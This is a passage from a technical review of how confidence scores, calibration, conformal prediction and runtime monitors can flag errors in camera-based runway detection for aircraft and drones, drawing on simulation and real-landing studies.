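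The model divides the runway's width into nine strips and estimates the probability that the drone is in each one. It bases these estimates on the current image, the network's recent estimates, the drone's probable position a moment earlier and the result of a check for unfamiliar images. The probabilities for the seven middle strips add up to the probability that the drone is within two metres of the runway's centre. The model also predicts this probability up to two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the drone would take to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre line.

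The researchers' industrial partners set the alarm threshold at a 30% chance of being outside the two-metre limit, using engineering judgement rather than a target false-alarm rate. They accepted this much risk to avoid stopping too often, and crossing the limit does not in itself mean leaving the runway. The software turns the probability into one of three commands: continue, slow down or stop. It also displays the probability to a safety crew observing the drone.

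In a flight simulator, the model detected errors that the network's own estimates missed. With one version of the network, under an overcast midday sky, those estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the drone was outside the limit. The model detected 99% but also wrongly flagged 20% of acceptable positions. On a clear late morning, the model detected 80% of cases, compared with 20% for the network's estimates, and wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable positions. With another version of the network, the model made no errors in any of three test conditions, which suggests that those tests were fairly easy.

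The statistical model includes its own image classifier, which the researchers built from about 37,000 simulated images with known positions, so it does more than read the network's confidence. Its success therefore supports adding a separate check, but is little evidence of how reliable a network's own confidence is.

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describe NASA's monitoring of a similar centreline tracker, also in simulation. They wrote 28 rules for the monitor to check during taxiing. For example, the network's output should neither freeze nor jump about, and the aircraft should not stay near the right-hand edge while pointing further right. Most rules allow short, infrequent violations, because otherwise the monitor would raise too many false alarms.

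Several rules came from tests that exposed weaknesses. The designers had trained one network only on images from 9 a.m., and it began to fail after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. One rule therefore limits operation to between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The researchers also simulated dirt on the lens and found that its position mattered more than its presence. One network performed better overall, but another was less sensitive to dirt in certain places, so the monitor switches to the second when dirt appears there.

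If neither network meets the requirements, a simpler fallback takes over. In the earlier version by He and colleagues, these fallbacks range from *dead reckoning* (estimating position from known speed and direction) to stopping and contacting a remote operator. Another rule limits how often the system may switch, since a score hovering near its threshold could otherwise cause repeated changes of control. The system can also phase in a change to avoid a sudden jerk in the steering.

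The monitor could accept a confidence score as an input, but the signals listed for the NASA case study don't include one. The rules use positions, speeds, image quality, time of day and similar information. He and Schumann show how to organise such a monitor, but they give no counts of false or missed alarms, so its reliability can't be judged from their work.

### Combining several monitors

False alarms add up when any one of many rules can trigger a response. If 28 rules each raised a false alarm on one run in 1,000, together they could interrupt as many as 28 runs in 1,000. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose combining probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Each monitor estimates the probability that one condition for safe operation holds, and a formula merges the estimates.

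Suppose one monitor gives a 0.9 probability that the camera is working within its design domain, and another gives 0.8 that the aircraft is responding normally to its controls. If safety requires both and the two are independent, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the same events tend to disrupt both conditions, the true probability that both hold can be as high as 0.8, so multiplying makes the alarm too cautious.

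When either of two sensors would be enough, assuming that they fail independently can instead understate the risk. With the same probabilities, independent sensors would both fail 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. If the same haze can blind both, they could both fail as much as 10% of the time, and the 2% estimate would miss most of the risk.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average error of the product, under assumptions that include a form of independence. If each monitor's probabilities are never more than e₁ and e₂ away from the true frequencies, and their outputs have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the limit is normally

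s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

With errors of at most 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, this comes to about 0.14, so two fairly accurate monitors could still produce a combined confidence that is off by 14 percentage points on average. The limit the researchers could prove for the error of a weighted average of the two probabilities never falls below 50 points. Logistic regression and a Bayesian calculation learn the combination from data, but they need recordings in which all the monitors ran together. If the probabilities are multiplied instead, separate teams can develop the monitors independently.

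The tests used a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the product ranked a random safe case above a random unsafe one 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the two monitors alone. For the underwater vehicle, the figures were 82%, 80% and 66%, and the Bayesian method reached 92%. Adjusting the monitors to be more cautious removed the product's overconfidence on the underwater vehicle but barely helped with the car, where the product still overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst range. The researchers suggest using such a score as an early warning and leaving the final judgement of safety to something else.

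## Does the score match the real error rate in familiar conditions?

Combining the probabilities of several monitors, as Ruchkin and colleagues propose, works only if each probability is accurate. A score is *calibrated* if outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

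P(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where the vertical bar means "given that". Few outputs share exactly the same confidence, so engineers check the condition approximately. They sort outputs into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 runway detections.

| Confidence range | Images | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
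|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 94% | 3 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = (100 × 5 + 200 × 8 + 700 × 3) / 1,000 = 4.2 percentage points

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap, which is 8 points here. The largest gap can also mislead. In the top bin, which has the smallest gap, the network made 42 errors in 700 images, twice the 21 that a confidence of 97% implies.

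In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that the neural networks of the day were usually well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that newer, larger networks tended to be overconfident. On small photographs sorted into 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%. In most of the group's tests on images and text, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

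Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly. After that, training can reduce the loss only by raising the confidence. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse. None of these tests involved aircraft, but runway networks are also large and learn in much the same way.

### Calibration of a predicted error size

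A network that marks runway corners predicts a range for each coordinate, and it is calibrated if the range contains the true coordinate as often as predicted. Valentin and colleagues define calibration with quantiles. For any fraction ρ, the true coordinate should lie below the ρ-quantile of the predicted distribution in a fraction ρ of cases. With a Gaussian prediction, for example, about 84% of true coordinates should lie below the estimate plus one standard deviation (σ).

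The researchers checked calibration on 1,261 LARD images kept out of training. They found the predictions close to calibrated but slightly overconfident, and suggest enlarging every σ by about 20%. Without that correction, if the errors are Gaussian, a range meant to contain 95% of true coordinates would contain about 90%. The correction was derived from these same images, so it needs checking on new ones.

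The 20% figure suggests that the researchers trained their network with the correct loss formula, despite the apparent misprint in the published version. A network trained on the formula as printed would need its σ values enlarged by about 41%.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use the forecast to decide which days to take an umbrella. Valentin and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they also measure *sharpness*, or how narrow the predictions are. For their network, sharpness is the size of σ.

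A confidence score can have zero expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless for an alarm. If a detector is right on 90% of images and assigns 90% confidence to every one, its ECE is zero. But an alarm that sounds below 85% confidence would never sound, and one that sounds below 95% would sound on every image. A useful score has to be low on images the detector gets wrong and high on those it gets right. Calibration error does not measure this property, which is called *ranking*.

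### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair for an overconfident classifier is *temperature scaling*. The software divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p₁ = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + exp(z₃/T))

The earlier example had logits of 4, 2 and 1 for runway, taxiway and road, which gave a confidence of 84.4% for runway. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 62.9%. Runway still has the highest confidence, so the network's accuracy doesn't change.

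Engineers choose T by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the usual kind of training loss, on held-out images. Because T is a single number, it is unlikely to overfit those images. In tests by Guo and colleagues, fitting T reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which adjusts each logit using all the others, instead raised it to 25.5% because it had far too many numbers to fit.

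Temperature scaling can fail when a network is very accurate. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that if the held-out set contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes every confidence 100%. A small set of easy runway images could well produce this result. One remedy they describe is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the procedure can lower confidence but never raise it.

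Temperature scaling has little effect on how images are ranked. When a network predicts error sizes, the equivalent step multiplies every σ by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. The order is also fixed for a classifier with two classes, but with three or more, two images can occasionally change places. Suppose the class probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20% for one image and 58%, 42% and 0% for another. At T = 2, the first image's confidence falls to 46%, below the second's, which falls to 54%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes such swaps as rare in practice.

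*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies systems that reject doubtful outputs. If a network is right on 90% of images, a perfect ranking by confidence would let the system accept exactly those images and reject the rest. Real systems fall short for several reasons, including ambiguous images, a weak network and errors in the ranking. Rescaling the scores barely changes the ranking errors. To reduce them, designers need a score that uses more information, such as the network's internal features or the disagreement among several networks.

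### When an alarm needs calibration

Some alarms work well even when the score is badly calibrated. If designers set the threshold by sorting held-out images by score, only the order of the scores matters. For example, if every predicted error is half the true size, the threshold is also halved, and the alarm sounds on the same images.

Some alarm thresholds, however, are meant as probabilities. Suppose the designers want to accept only outputs with at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so they set the alarm to sound below 99% confidence. If outputs scored at 99% are really right 95% of the time, the system accepts five times the intended risk at that score, and nothing in flight reveals the mismatch.

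Calibration also matters when software combines the camera with other sensors. The usual method gives each sensor a weight of 1/σ². Suppose the camera and satellite navigation each have a true σ of 10 metres, but the camera's stated σ is 5 metres. The camera then gets 80% of the weight instead of half. The combined position has a stated σ of about 4.5 metres but a true σ of 8.2 metres, which is worse than the 7.1 metres that correct weights would give.

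### Airbus's test on real landings

Klushyn and colleagues provide the strongest evidence so far on calibration in real landings. The layers they add to a frozen detector learn from its errors, but the errors seen in training differ from those in use. In one of the two detector families they tested, training matches many candidate predictions to each object, and the finished system would discard most of those predictions. The researchers therefore give more weight to candidates with high detection confidence. They also divide each weight by the object's area so that large objects don't dominate training. This matters for landing, where the runway grows from a small strip to fill much of the image.

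After training, they calibrate the predicted errors on separate images. They multiply each predicted error, σ, by a constant specific to the type of point, such as a left knee or a particular runway corner. This is temperature scaling applied to error sizes. A second version replaces the Gaussian with a *Student-t distribution*, which has a similar bell shape but gives large errors a higher probability.

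They use two measures of calibration. The *average coverage error* compares the stated share of true points inside the predicted ellipses with the actual share, at every level from 1% to 99%. The *expected normalised calibration error* (ENCE) sorts points into bins by predicted error and compares the predicted and actual error sizes in each bin. An ENCE of 0.04 means the predicted error sizes are off by about 4% on average.

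The comparison below uses the COCO photographs of people and the small version of YOLO26, a recent detector with a built-in uncertainty estimate. Higher is better only in the last column.

| Source of the uncertainty | Average coverage error | ENCE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layers, before calibration | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.927 |
| Extra layers, Gaussian calibration | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.927 |
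| Extra layers, Student-t calibration | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.927 |
| Built-in estimate | 0.042 | 0.394 | 0.909 |
| Built-in estimate, after rescaling | 0.014 | 0.355 | 0.910 |

The built-in estimate has fairly good coverage, and rescaling improves it further. But even after rescaling, its ENCE is still about eight times that of the extra layers with Gaussian calibration, because the predicted error does not change enough, or in the right places, from one point to the next. Checking coverage alone would not reveal this problem, which is a milder version of the one with the forecaster who always says 30%.

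The ranking scores barely change with calibration, as the theory predicts. A random order would score 0.769, and ranking by the detector's visibility score gives 0.899. On the large version of YOLO26, the extra layers scored 0.950 and the built-in estimate scored 0.941.

Gaussian calibration improved the ENCE but made coverage slightly worse because some errors on COCO were unusually large, a pattern known as *heavy tails*. Klushyn and colleagues trace this partly to the loss used to train the original detectors. That loss levels off as an error grows, which stops a few badly labelled images from dominating training but also means that training does little to correct the network's worst errors. In the loss's own units, an error of 4 has about 1/450 of the influence on training that an error of 1 has.

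A Student-t distribution can describe such errors better. Its degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. With five degrees of freedom, about one error in 280 is larger than four standard deviations, compared with about one in 16,000 for a Gaussian.

These COCO results probably leave out some of the worst failures. The researchers measure calibration only where the detector has found the right person, because an error in marking a knee means little if the detector has found the wrong object. An aircraft would still have to handle detections in the wrong place.

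For the landing test, Klushyn and colleagues used more than a million real images from aircraft cameras at several airports. The recordings begin about six kilometres from the runway and continue to touchdown, by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night. The researchers used 80% of the images for training, 10% for testing, and 5% each for validation and calibration. They took the aircraft's reference position from differential GPS, which corrects GPS positions using a ground station at a known location.

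They chose a small detector for speed. They kept the Gaussian version because the navigation software that combines the camera with other sensors is designed for Gaussian errors.

The predicted errors for the runway corners matched the real ones well. Coverage was close to the stated level across the range, and calibration was similar for small and large runways. Discarding the least certain corners improved coverage further. The researchers plot these results but don't give the summary numbers they give for COCO, so it is hard to say exactly how much better the Gaussian fits runways than it fits people.

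The region of uncertainty around the aircraft was less well calibrated. Klushyn and colleagues say that fixing this would require calibrating the whole chain from image to position, which they did not attempt. This gap is serious for a confidence alarm because the alert limit for a landing is in metres, while the well-calibrated numbers are in pixels.

The navigation software may introduce a further problem when it combines successive images. The system treats each image separately, and the software assumes that errors in successive images are unrelated. If a patch of glare caused the same error in 30 images in a row, averaging them would shrink the stated σ by a factor of about 5.5 without reducing the real error. The σ for the combined position could then be far too small even if the σ for each image was well calibrated.

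### Conformal prediction

Zouzou and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to put a margin around the runway box. This method does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The margin is meant to be large enough in a chosen share of future cases. If the box contains fewer than three corners, the position calculation becomes unreliable.

The procedure begins with labelled images that the detector did not train on. For each image, the software measures how far each side of the predicted box would have to move outward to contain the runway. It sorts these distances separately for the left, right, top and bottom, and picks a high value from each list as that side's margin. It then adds the four margins to every new box.

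The designers choose the failure rate they will accept, α. Because any of the four sides can fail, Zouzou and colleagues allow each one a quarter of α, a step known as a *Bonferroni correction*. They set α at 30%, so each side may fail 7.5% of the time. With 399 calibration images, for example, the margin for each side would be the 370th smallest distance on its list. The guarantee is

P(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α

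which is 70% here.

The tests covered two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and two kinds of margin, one a fixed number of pixels and the other proportional to the size of the bounding box.

| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
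| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four exceeded the 70% target. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the excess to the Bonferroni correction, which assumes the worst case, that no two sides ever fail on the same image.

The margins made the boxes much more likely to contain the whole runway. Without them, the detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, which requires only a good overlap with the runway. They scored about 1 on a stricter version that also requires the box to contain the whole runway, because their boxes almost always cut off part of it. With margins, the stricter score rose to between 53 and 57.

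The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new image with any calibration image would make no statistical difference. Images drawn at random from the same collection of approaches meet this condition, but images from an approach in a new kind of weather do not.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images. If half the images were taken close to the runway and half far away, coverage could be 90% for the close images and 50% for the distant ones and still average 70%. A fixed margin also cannot serve as an alarm, because it is the same for a clear image and a doubtful one. To produce one, designers would have to combine the method with a score that varies from image to image, as Zouzou and colleagues recommend.

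A 30% failure rate is far too high for landing, and lowering it takes more data. With the Bonferroni correction, the method needs at least 4/α − 1 calibration images to produce a finite margin, where α is the allowed failure rate. That is 13 images for a rate of 30%, 3,999 for 0.1%, and about 40 million for one in ten million.

### Rare errors

The same shortage of data limits every method of checking a score. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

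(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Valentin and colleagues used a validation set of 1,261 images. If a landing network made no dangerous errors on that many images, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one in 420.

Aviation targets for undetected dangerous errors can be near one in ten million. Showing that a system meets such a target by testing alone would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure. The million images from Airbus fall well short of that, and they are far from independent. If the cameras recorded 30 images a second, a million images would cover about 400 approaches. With no failures in 400 approaches, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.75% per approach.

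An average calibration error, such as expected calibration error (ECE), reveals very little about accuracy at very high confidence levels. Suppose a network reports 99.99999% confidence on every image but is wrong once in 1,000. Its ECE is only 0.1 percentage points, which would count as excellent in published comparisons, yet errors are 10,000 times as common as its confidence implies. Klushyn and colleagues use average coverage error, which has a similar limitation because it stops at the 99% level.

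Designers can try to estimate how often rare, large errors occur by assuming a shape for the error distribution and extending it beyond the data. With a Gaussian, an error larger than 5.3σ should occur about once in ten million cases. If σ is underestimated by as much as Valentin and colleagues found, the true rate is about 90 times higher. If the errors instead follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same σ, the true rate is about one in 1,000. Both departures from the assumed Gaussian are hard to see in the middle of the distribution, where nearly all the data are.

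Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* that certification requires guarantees that account for faulty measurements. A score calibrated on ordinary images cannot provide such a guarantee, because the faults that matter most may be too rare to appear in the calibration data.

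## Does confidence fall when the aircraft meets something unfamiliar?

Calibration data cannot cover every fault, so an alarm's value depends partly on how the confidence score changes in conditions absent from both the training and calibration data. Fog often lowers the score, but other changes leave it unchanged or raise it, and designers can't always predict which will happen.

### How a network can be confidently wrong

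Suppose a simple classifier tells runways from roads by a single number x, the contrast between the painted markings and the surface around them. In the training images, runways have a contrast of about 3 and roads about 1. Training produces the rule

P(runway) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − 2)))

which is the softmax formula for two classes whose logits differ by 2(x − 2).

| Scene | Contrast (x) | Answer | Confidence |
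|---|---|---|---|
| Runway on a clear day | 3 | Runway | 88% |
| Runway in light fog | 2.2 | Runway | 60% |
| Runway in thick fog | 0.5 | Road | 95% |
| Wet road in low sun | 8 | Runway | 99.999% |

An alarm set at 75% sounds only in light fog, where the answer is right. Both wrong answers have higher confidence than the correct clear-day answer. The confidence score depends on an image's distance from the dividing line at x = 2, and images outside the training range can be very far from that line.

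Real networks have many more inputs, but most consist largely of pieces that behave linearly. Far enough from the training data in any one direction, the logits follow straight lines, and if those lines diverge, the largest probability approaches 100%. Pixel values have an upper limit, which restricts how far a real image can be from the training data, but a saturated or faulty sensor can still produce images well outside the training range.

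Adversarial inputs work by similar arithmetic. An attacker changes every pixel value slightly, in whichever direction favours the wrong class. If the 150,000 or so values in a landing image have an average weight of 0.005 in the difference between two logits, changing each value by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) shifts that difference by 0.005 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 7.5. That is enough to turn a correct answer with 95% confidence into a wrong one with 99% confidence, though a person might not see the change.

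A different weakness of predicted error sizes is that they can be specific to the conditions in the training images, as Klushyn and colleagues say theirs are. Even new airports may be enough to increase a network's errors. Valentin and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a corner-marking network, one starting from a network already trained on a large general collection of images and the other starting from scratch. Their mean errors were 1.6 and 1.7 pixels on the training images, but 4.4 and 7.4 pixels on the test images.

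Bougacha and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, put different airports in its training and test sets, so new runways probably explain part of the increase. Neither version predicted the size of its own errors. If they had learned to do so from their training errors alone, they would have underestimated their errors on the test images by a factor of nearly three for one version and more than four for the other. Calibration on held-out images can correct this, but only for the kinds of airport and weather in those images.

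The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake. If every training runway has clear white markings at its near end, five networks may all rely on those markings and predict the same wrong corners when snow hides them. Valentin and colleagues point out that an image can meet every condition of the design domain and cause no disagreement in an ensemble, even though the network has failed to detect the runway's features. Their own network marks four corners even in a picture with no runway, because it places each corner at a weighted average of 256 grid positions and the weights always add up to one.

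Networks of different designs may share fewer mistakes. Zouzou and colleagues found no clear correlation between how accurately YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 placed their boxes on the same runway images. But both detectors were very accurate on these images, so the comparison provides little evidence about large errors in unfamiliar conditions.

### Fog, simulators and extra sensors

*Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV-UGV Cooperative Systems* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who showed that a model can look accurate in standard tests but become much less trustworthy when the data change.

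Recent drone studies provide some direct evidence on fog. They usually add it to clear images with a standard formula:

observed colour = true colour × t + fog colour × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. When visibility is six kilometres, β is about 0.5 per kilometre. The contrast of runway markings then falls to 14% of its true value at four kilometres but only to 61% at one kilometre. A landing camera should therefore have the most trouble early in the approach, when there is still time to go around.

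*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone detectors on camera images. As the fog thickened, a detector trained only on clear images lost confidence, and from about level 4 on the study's fog scale it made no confident correct detections. The boxes it still drew were accurate. This is fairly encouraging for a confidence alarm, provided the alarm also sounds when a box is missing.

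A second detector, trained with fog, performed better. Many of its correct detections had confidence near 0.8 at every fog level. But a larger share of its detections were false in thicker fog, so a detection with a score of 0.8 is probably less reliable in thick fog than in clear air, unless the extra false detections all had low scores.

*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also found that most of the harm from fog came from missed detections. Using image-restoration software to remove the fog made the images look better, but detection did not improve in proportion.

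Adding a second sensor does not guarantee a more useful confidence score. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that combines a colour camera with a thermal one. The combined confidence had an expected calibration error of only 5.7 percentage points. But on the frames where the system could act on it, the combined uncertainty ranged only from 0.009 to 0.046, which leaves little room for an alarm threshold. It was also not the system's best signal for detecting failures. The low calibration error is partly due to the test data. Most frames contained a drone, so a model that was usually confident and right would look well calibrated anyway.

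For landing, the evidence on changed image sources is more about accuracy than confidence. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven runway detectors on different combinations of five image generators. The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while the one trained on all five sources did best on average. A detector can therefore depend heavily on how one simulator draws runways, but these results don't show whether its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Moving from simulated to real images may be harder still. Dario and colleagues left real landing images out of their monitor tests because they had trained their detector only on synthetic ones.

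### Why a conformal guarantee lapses

A change in the weather can break the exchangeability on which a conformal guarantee depends. Suppose that errors in clear weather follow a bell curve and the designers choose a margin that contains 90% of them. If haze doubles the errors, the same margin contains only 59%. The software still adds the same number of pixels, so its output doesn't show that the errors have grown.

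*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much the failure rate can rise when conditions change. With a large calibration set, the limit is about 2d − d², where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new error distributions give to any one event. If d is 0.1, a failure rate of 10% could rise to about 29%. The limit depends on the errors rather than the images, so a change in scenery that doesn't affect the errors doesn't raise the failure rate. But designers need labelled data from the new conditions to estimate d, and they have none in a truly new situation.

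The size of a change also does not fully predict its effect. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study using data from the COVID-19 period, found only a weak correlation (0.29) between its measure of a model's vulnerability and how far the data had shifted.

Coverage can fail even when every condition is familiar, if their proportions change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports tests on varying mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target on some mixtures. Calibrating for the worst kind of data met the target on all of them but made the predictions far more cautious than necessary. An airline that calibrated a landing system mostly on summer approaches could face the same choice in winter between missing the target and being too cautious.

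The aircraft's response to an alarm can also undermine the guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that changing a system's safety margins changes its behaviour, and therefore the errors the margins have to cover. For example, an aircraft that changes its path after a low score will collect different images from those in the calibration flights.

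### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

If confidence does not reliably fall in new conditions, a separate detector could reject unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues consider this a poor substitute for detecting errors. They built 27 test sets and ran two networks on each. Nine sets contained new kinds of object, nine contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and nine contained adversarial images.

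Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses the network's errors on familiar ones, and those errors make up much more of the total when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar images and wrong on every image of a new object. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, the network makes 10,600 errors and the detector catches 10,000 of them, or 94%. If only 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the network makes 694 errors and the detector catches 100, or 14%. Routine flying is probably closer to the second case.

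Guérin and colleagues also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear definition. When they gradually brightened a set of images, they found no obvious brightness at which the images became unfamiliar. They cite research showing that, mathematically, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images. Only the training images are unambiguously familiar.

The choice of test affects which monitor looks best. The researchers compared six monitors, first on detecting unfamiliar images and then on detecting errors, and the rankings differed. One method, which draws boxes around the network's internal values, was clearly the most cautious at catching errors, but the unfamiliarity tests did not show this. Fitting this method only to training images that the network had classified correctly raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections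 that were justified stayed at 68%.

When nobody knows how a network performs in some condition, rejecting its output is still a sensible precaution, even if the output might be right. Suppose a missed error is 1,000 times as bad as a needless go-around. Rejecting an output is then worthwhile whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 0.1%. To show that the chance is lower than this, engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, and they have no trials for an untested condition.

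The landing data give this reply mixed support. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find a runway only when the aircraft was inside the design domain for it. The detector still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was just outside that domain. A strict precaution would have discarded those correct detections but protected the aircraft in the other 3,546 cases. When the researchers included such runways in training, the detector found 7,808 of them. Testing and training in the new conditions therefore removed much of the need for the precaution.

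Rejecting unfamiliar images can discard a large share of correct detections, which is a serious problem if the rejected conditions are common. In the thickest artificial fog that Dario and colleagues tested, a simple check for unfamiliar images let through very few errors but rejected about 94% of the images on which the detector was right. Such a check seems sound for rare conditions that nobody has tested, but it is a poor permanent rule for ordinary bad weather.

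Engineers also cannot measure how often a detector will catch unfamiliar inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they can measure its false alarms on familiar data, but have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone switches to a fallback when several predictions disagree too much. Its designers used 360 familiar flights to set the threshold, allowing about 0.05 needless fallbacks a minute, or one every 20 minutes. This method limits false alarms but does not give a rate of missed alarms.

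Simple boundaries are easier to assess. In the 2022 paper's example, a component is designed for vehicles in Germany. If half of all use outside the intended conditions happens abroad, a location check that detects 99% of those cases catches at least 49.5% of the total. An aircraft could likewise use its position to reject airports for which nobody has tested the landing system.

### Predicting unsafe outcomes directly

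A wrong output does not always endanger the aircraft, because the rest of the system may correct for it. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) claims to be the first empirical study of how well uncertainty estimates match unsafe states during drone flights. It also notes that planning and control software typically ignores the uncertainty of earlier components.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting safety violations instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The first test uses a small neural network that pushes a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A run is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of its starting point for 20 steps. The researchers varied the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass, and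 ran 100 simulations for each setting.

Many of the changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the cart stayed well within its safety limits. An alarm for unfamiliar movements would therefore have sounded in many runs that ended safely. On average, the controller handled changes in the pole's mass, but it tended to do worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths.

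The monitor itself predicts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five. It then calculates the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, minus the required clearance. If the result is smaller than a safety margin, the alarm sounds. The margin comes from *adaptive conformal prediction*, which adjusts its working failure rate after each step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest margin proved too small and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues chose δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each failure lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. Nine successes offset one failure, so the long-run failure rate settles at 10% whatever the conditions.

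The guarantee is weaker over short periods. With these settings, the average failure rate over T steps can be as high as 0.1 + 21/T, which is 20.5% for a run of 200 steps and about 10.9%, or 261 frames, for an approach with 2,400 camera frames. The guarantee does not control when those failures occur, so many could come soon after conditions change.

Wider margins also cause more false alarms. To reduce these alarms, the researchers save the cases where the monitor predicted badly and train extra predictors on them. The software then chooses the predictor that best fits the current situation. The researchers tested the system on a simulated small car in a hallway, with missing or noisy readings from its laser distance sensor, and on a simulated race car with more traffic than in training. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of safety violations the monitor missed, and the second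 is the share of its alarms that were false.

| Method | Five laser rays missing | Noisy laser | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 52% / 0% | 21% / 3% | 18% / 29% |
| Ordinary conformal margin | 44% / 15% | 10% / 21% | 10% / 33% |
| Adaptive margin | 44% / 8% | 4% / 39% | 3% / 46% |
| Adaptive margin and extra predictors | 6% / 24% | 2% / 21% | 2% / 41% |

The full method missed few violations and usually gave nearly the longest warning possible, between 4.7 and 5 steps. But its extra predictors were trained on data from the same changed conditions, so those conditions were no longer really new. The third row is a better guide to a first encounter. With five rays missing, the adaptive margin alone missed 44% of violations, no better than the ordinary margin. False alarms were common in familiar conditions too. For the small car, the adaptive margin cut missed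 violations from 60% to 10%, but 44% of its alarms were false.

All these tests took place in simulation, and Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the vehicle and every obstacle. It needs them to predict a violation and to check whether its last margin was large enough. In a camera-based landing, the aircraft's position is the quantity in doubt, so the method would need an independent position source, such as accurate satellite navigation. An aircraft with such a source depends less on the camera.

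## What can check the model's output besides its own confidence?

The landing software stores the surveyed position of each runway corner, which does not come from the camera, and can use it to check where the network has marked the corners in the image. If all four marks are correct, a single camera position and angle will account for them. When one corner is misplaced, there may be no position and angle that fits all four marks, and the software can detect this mismatch without knowing where the aircraft really is.

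### How satellite receivers check themselves

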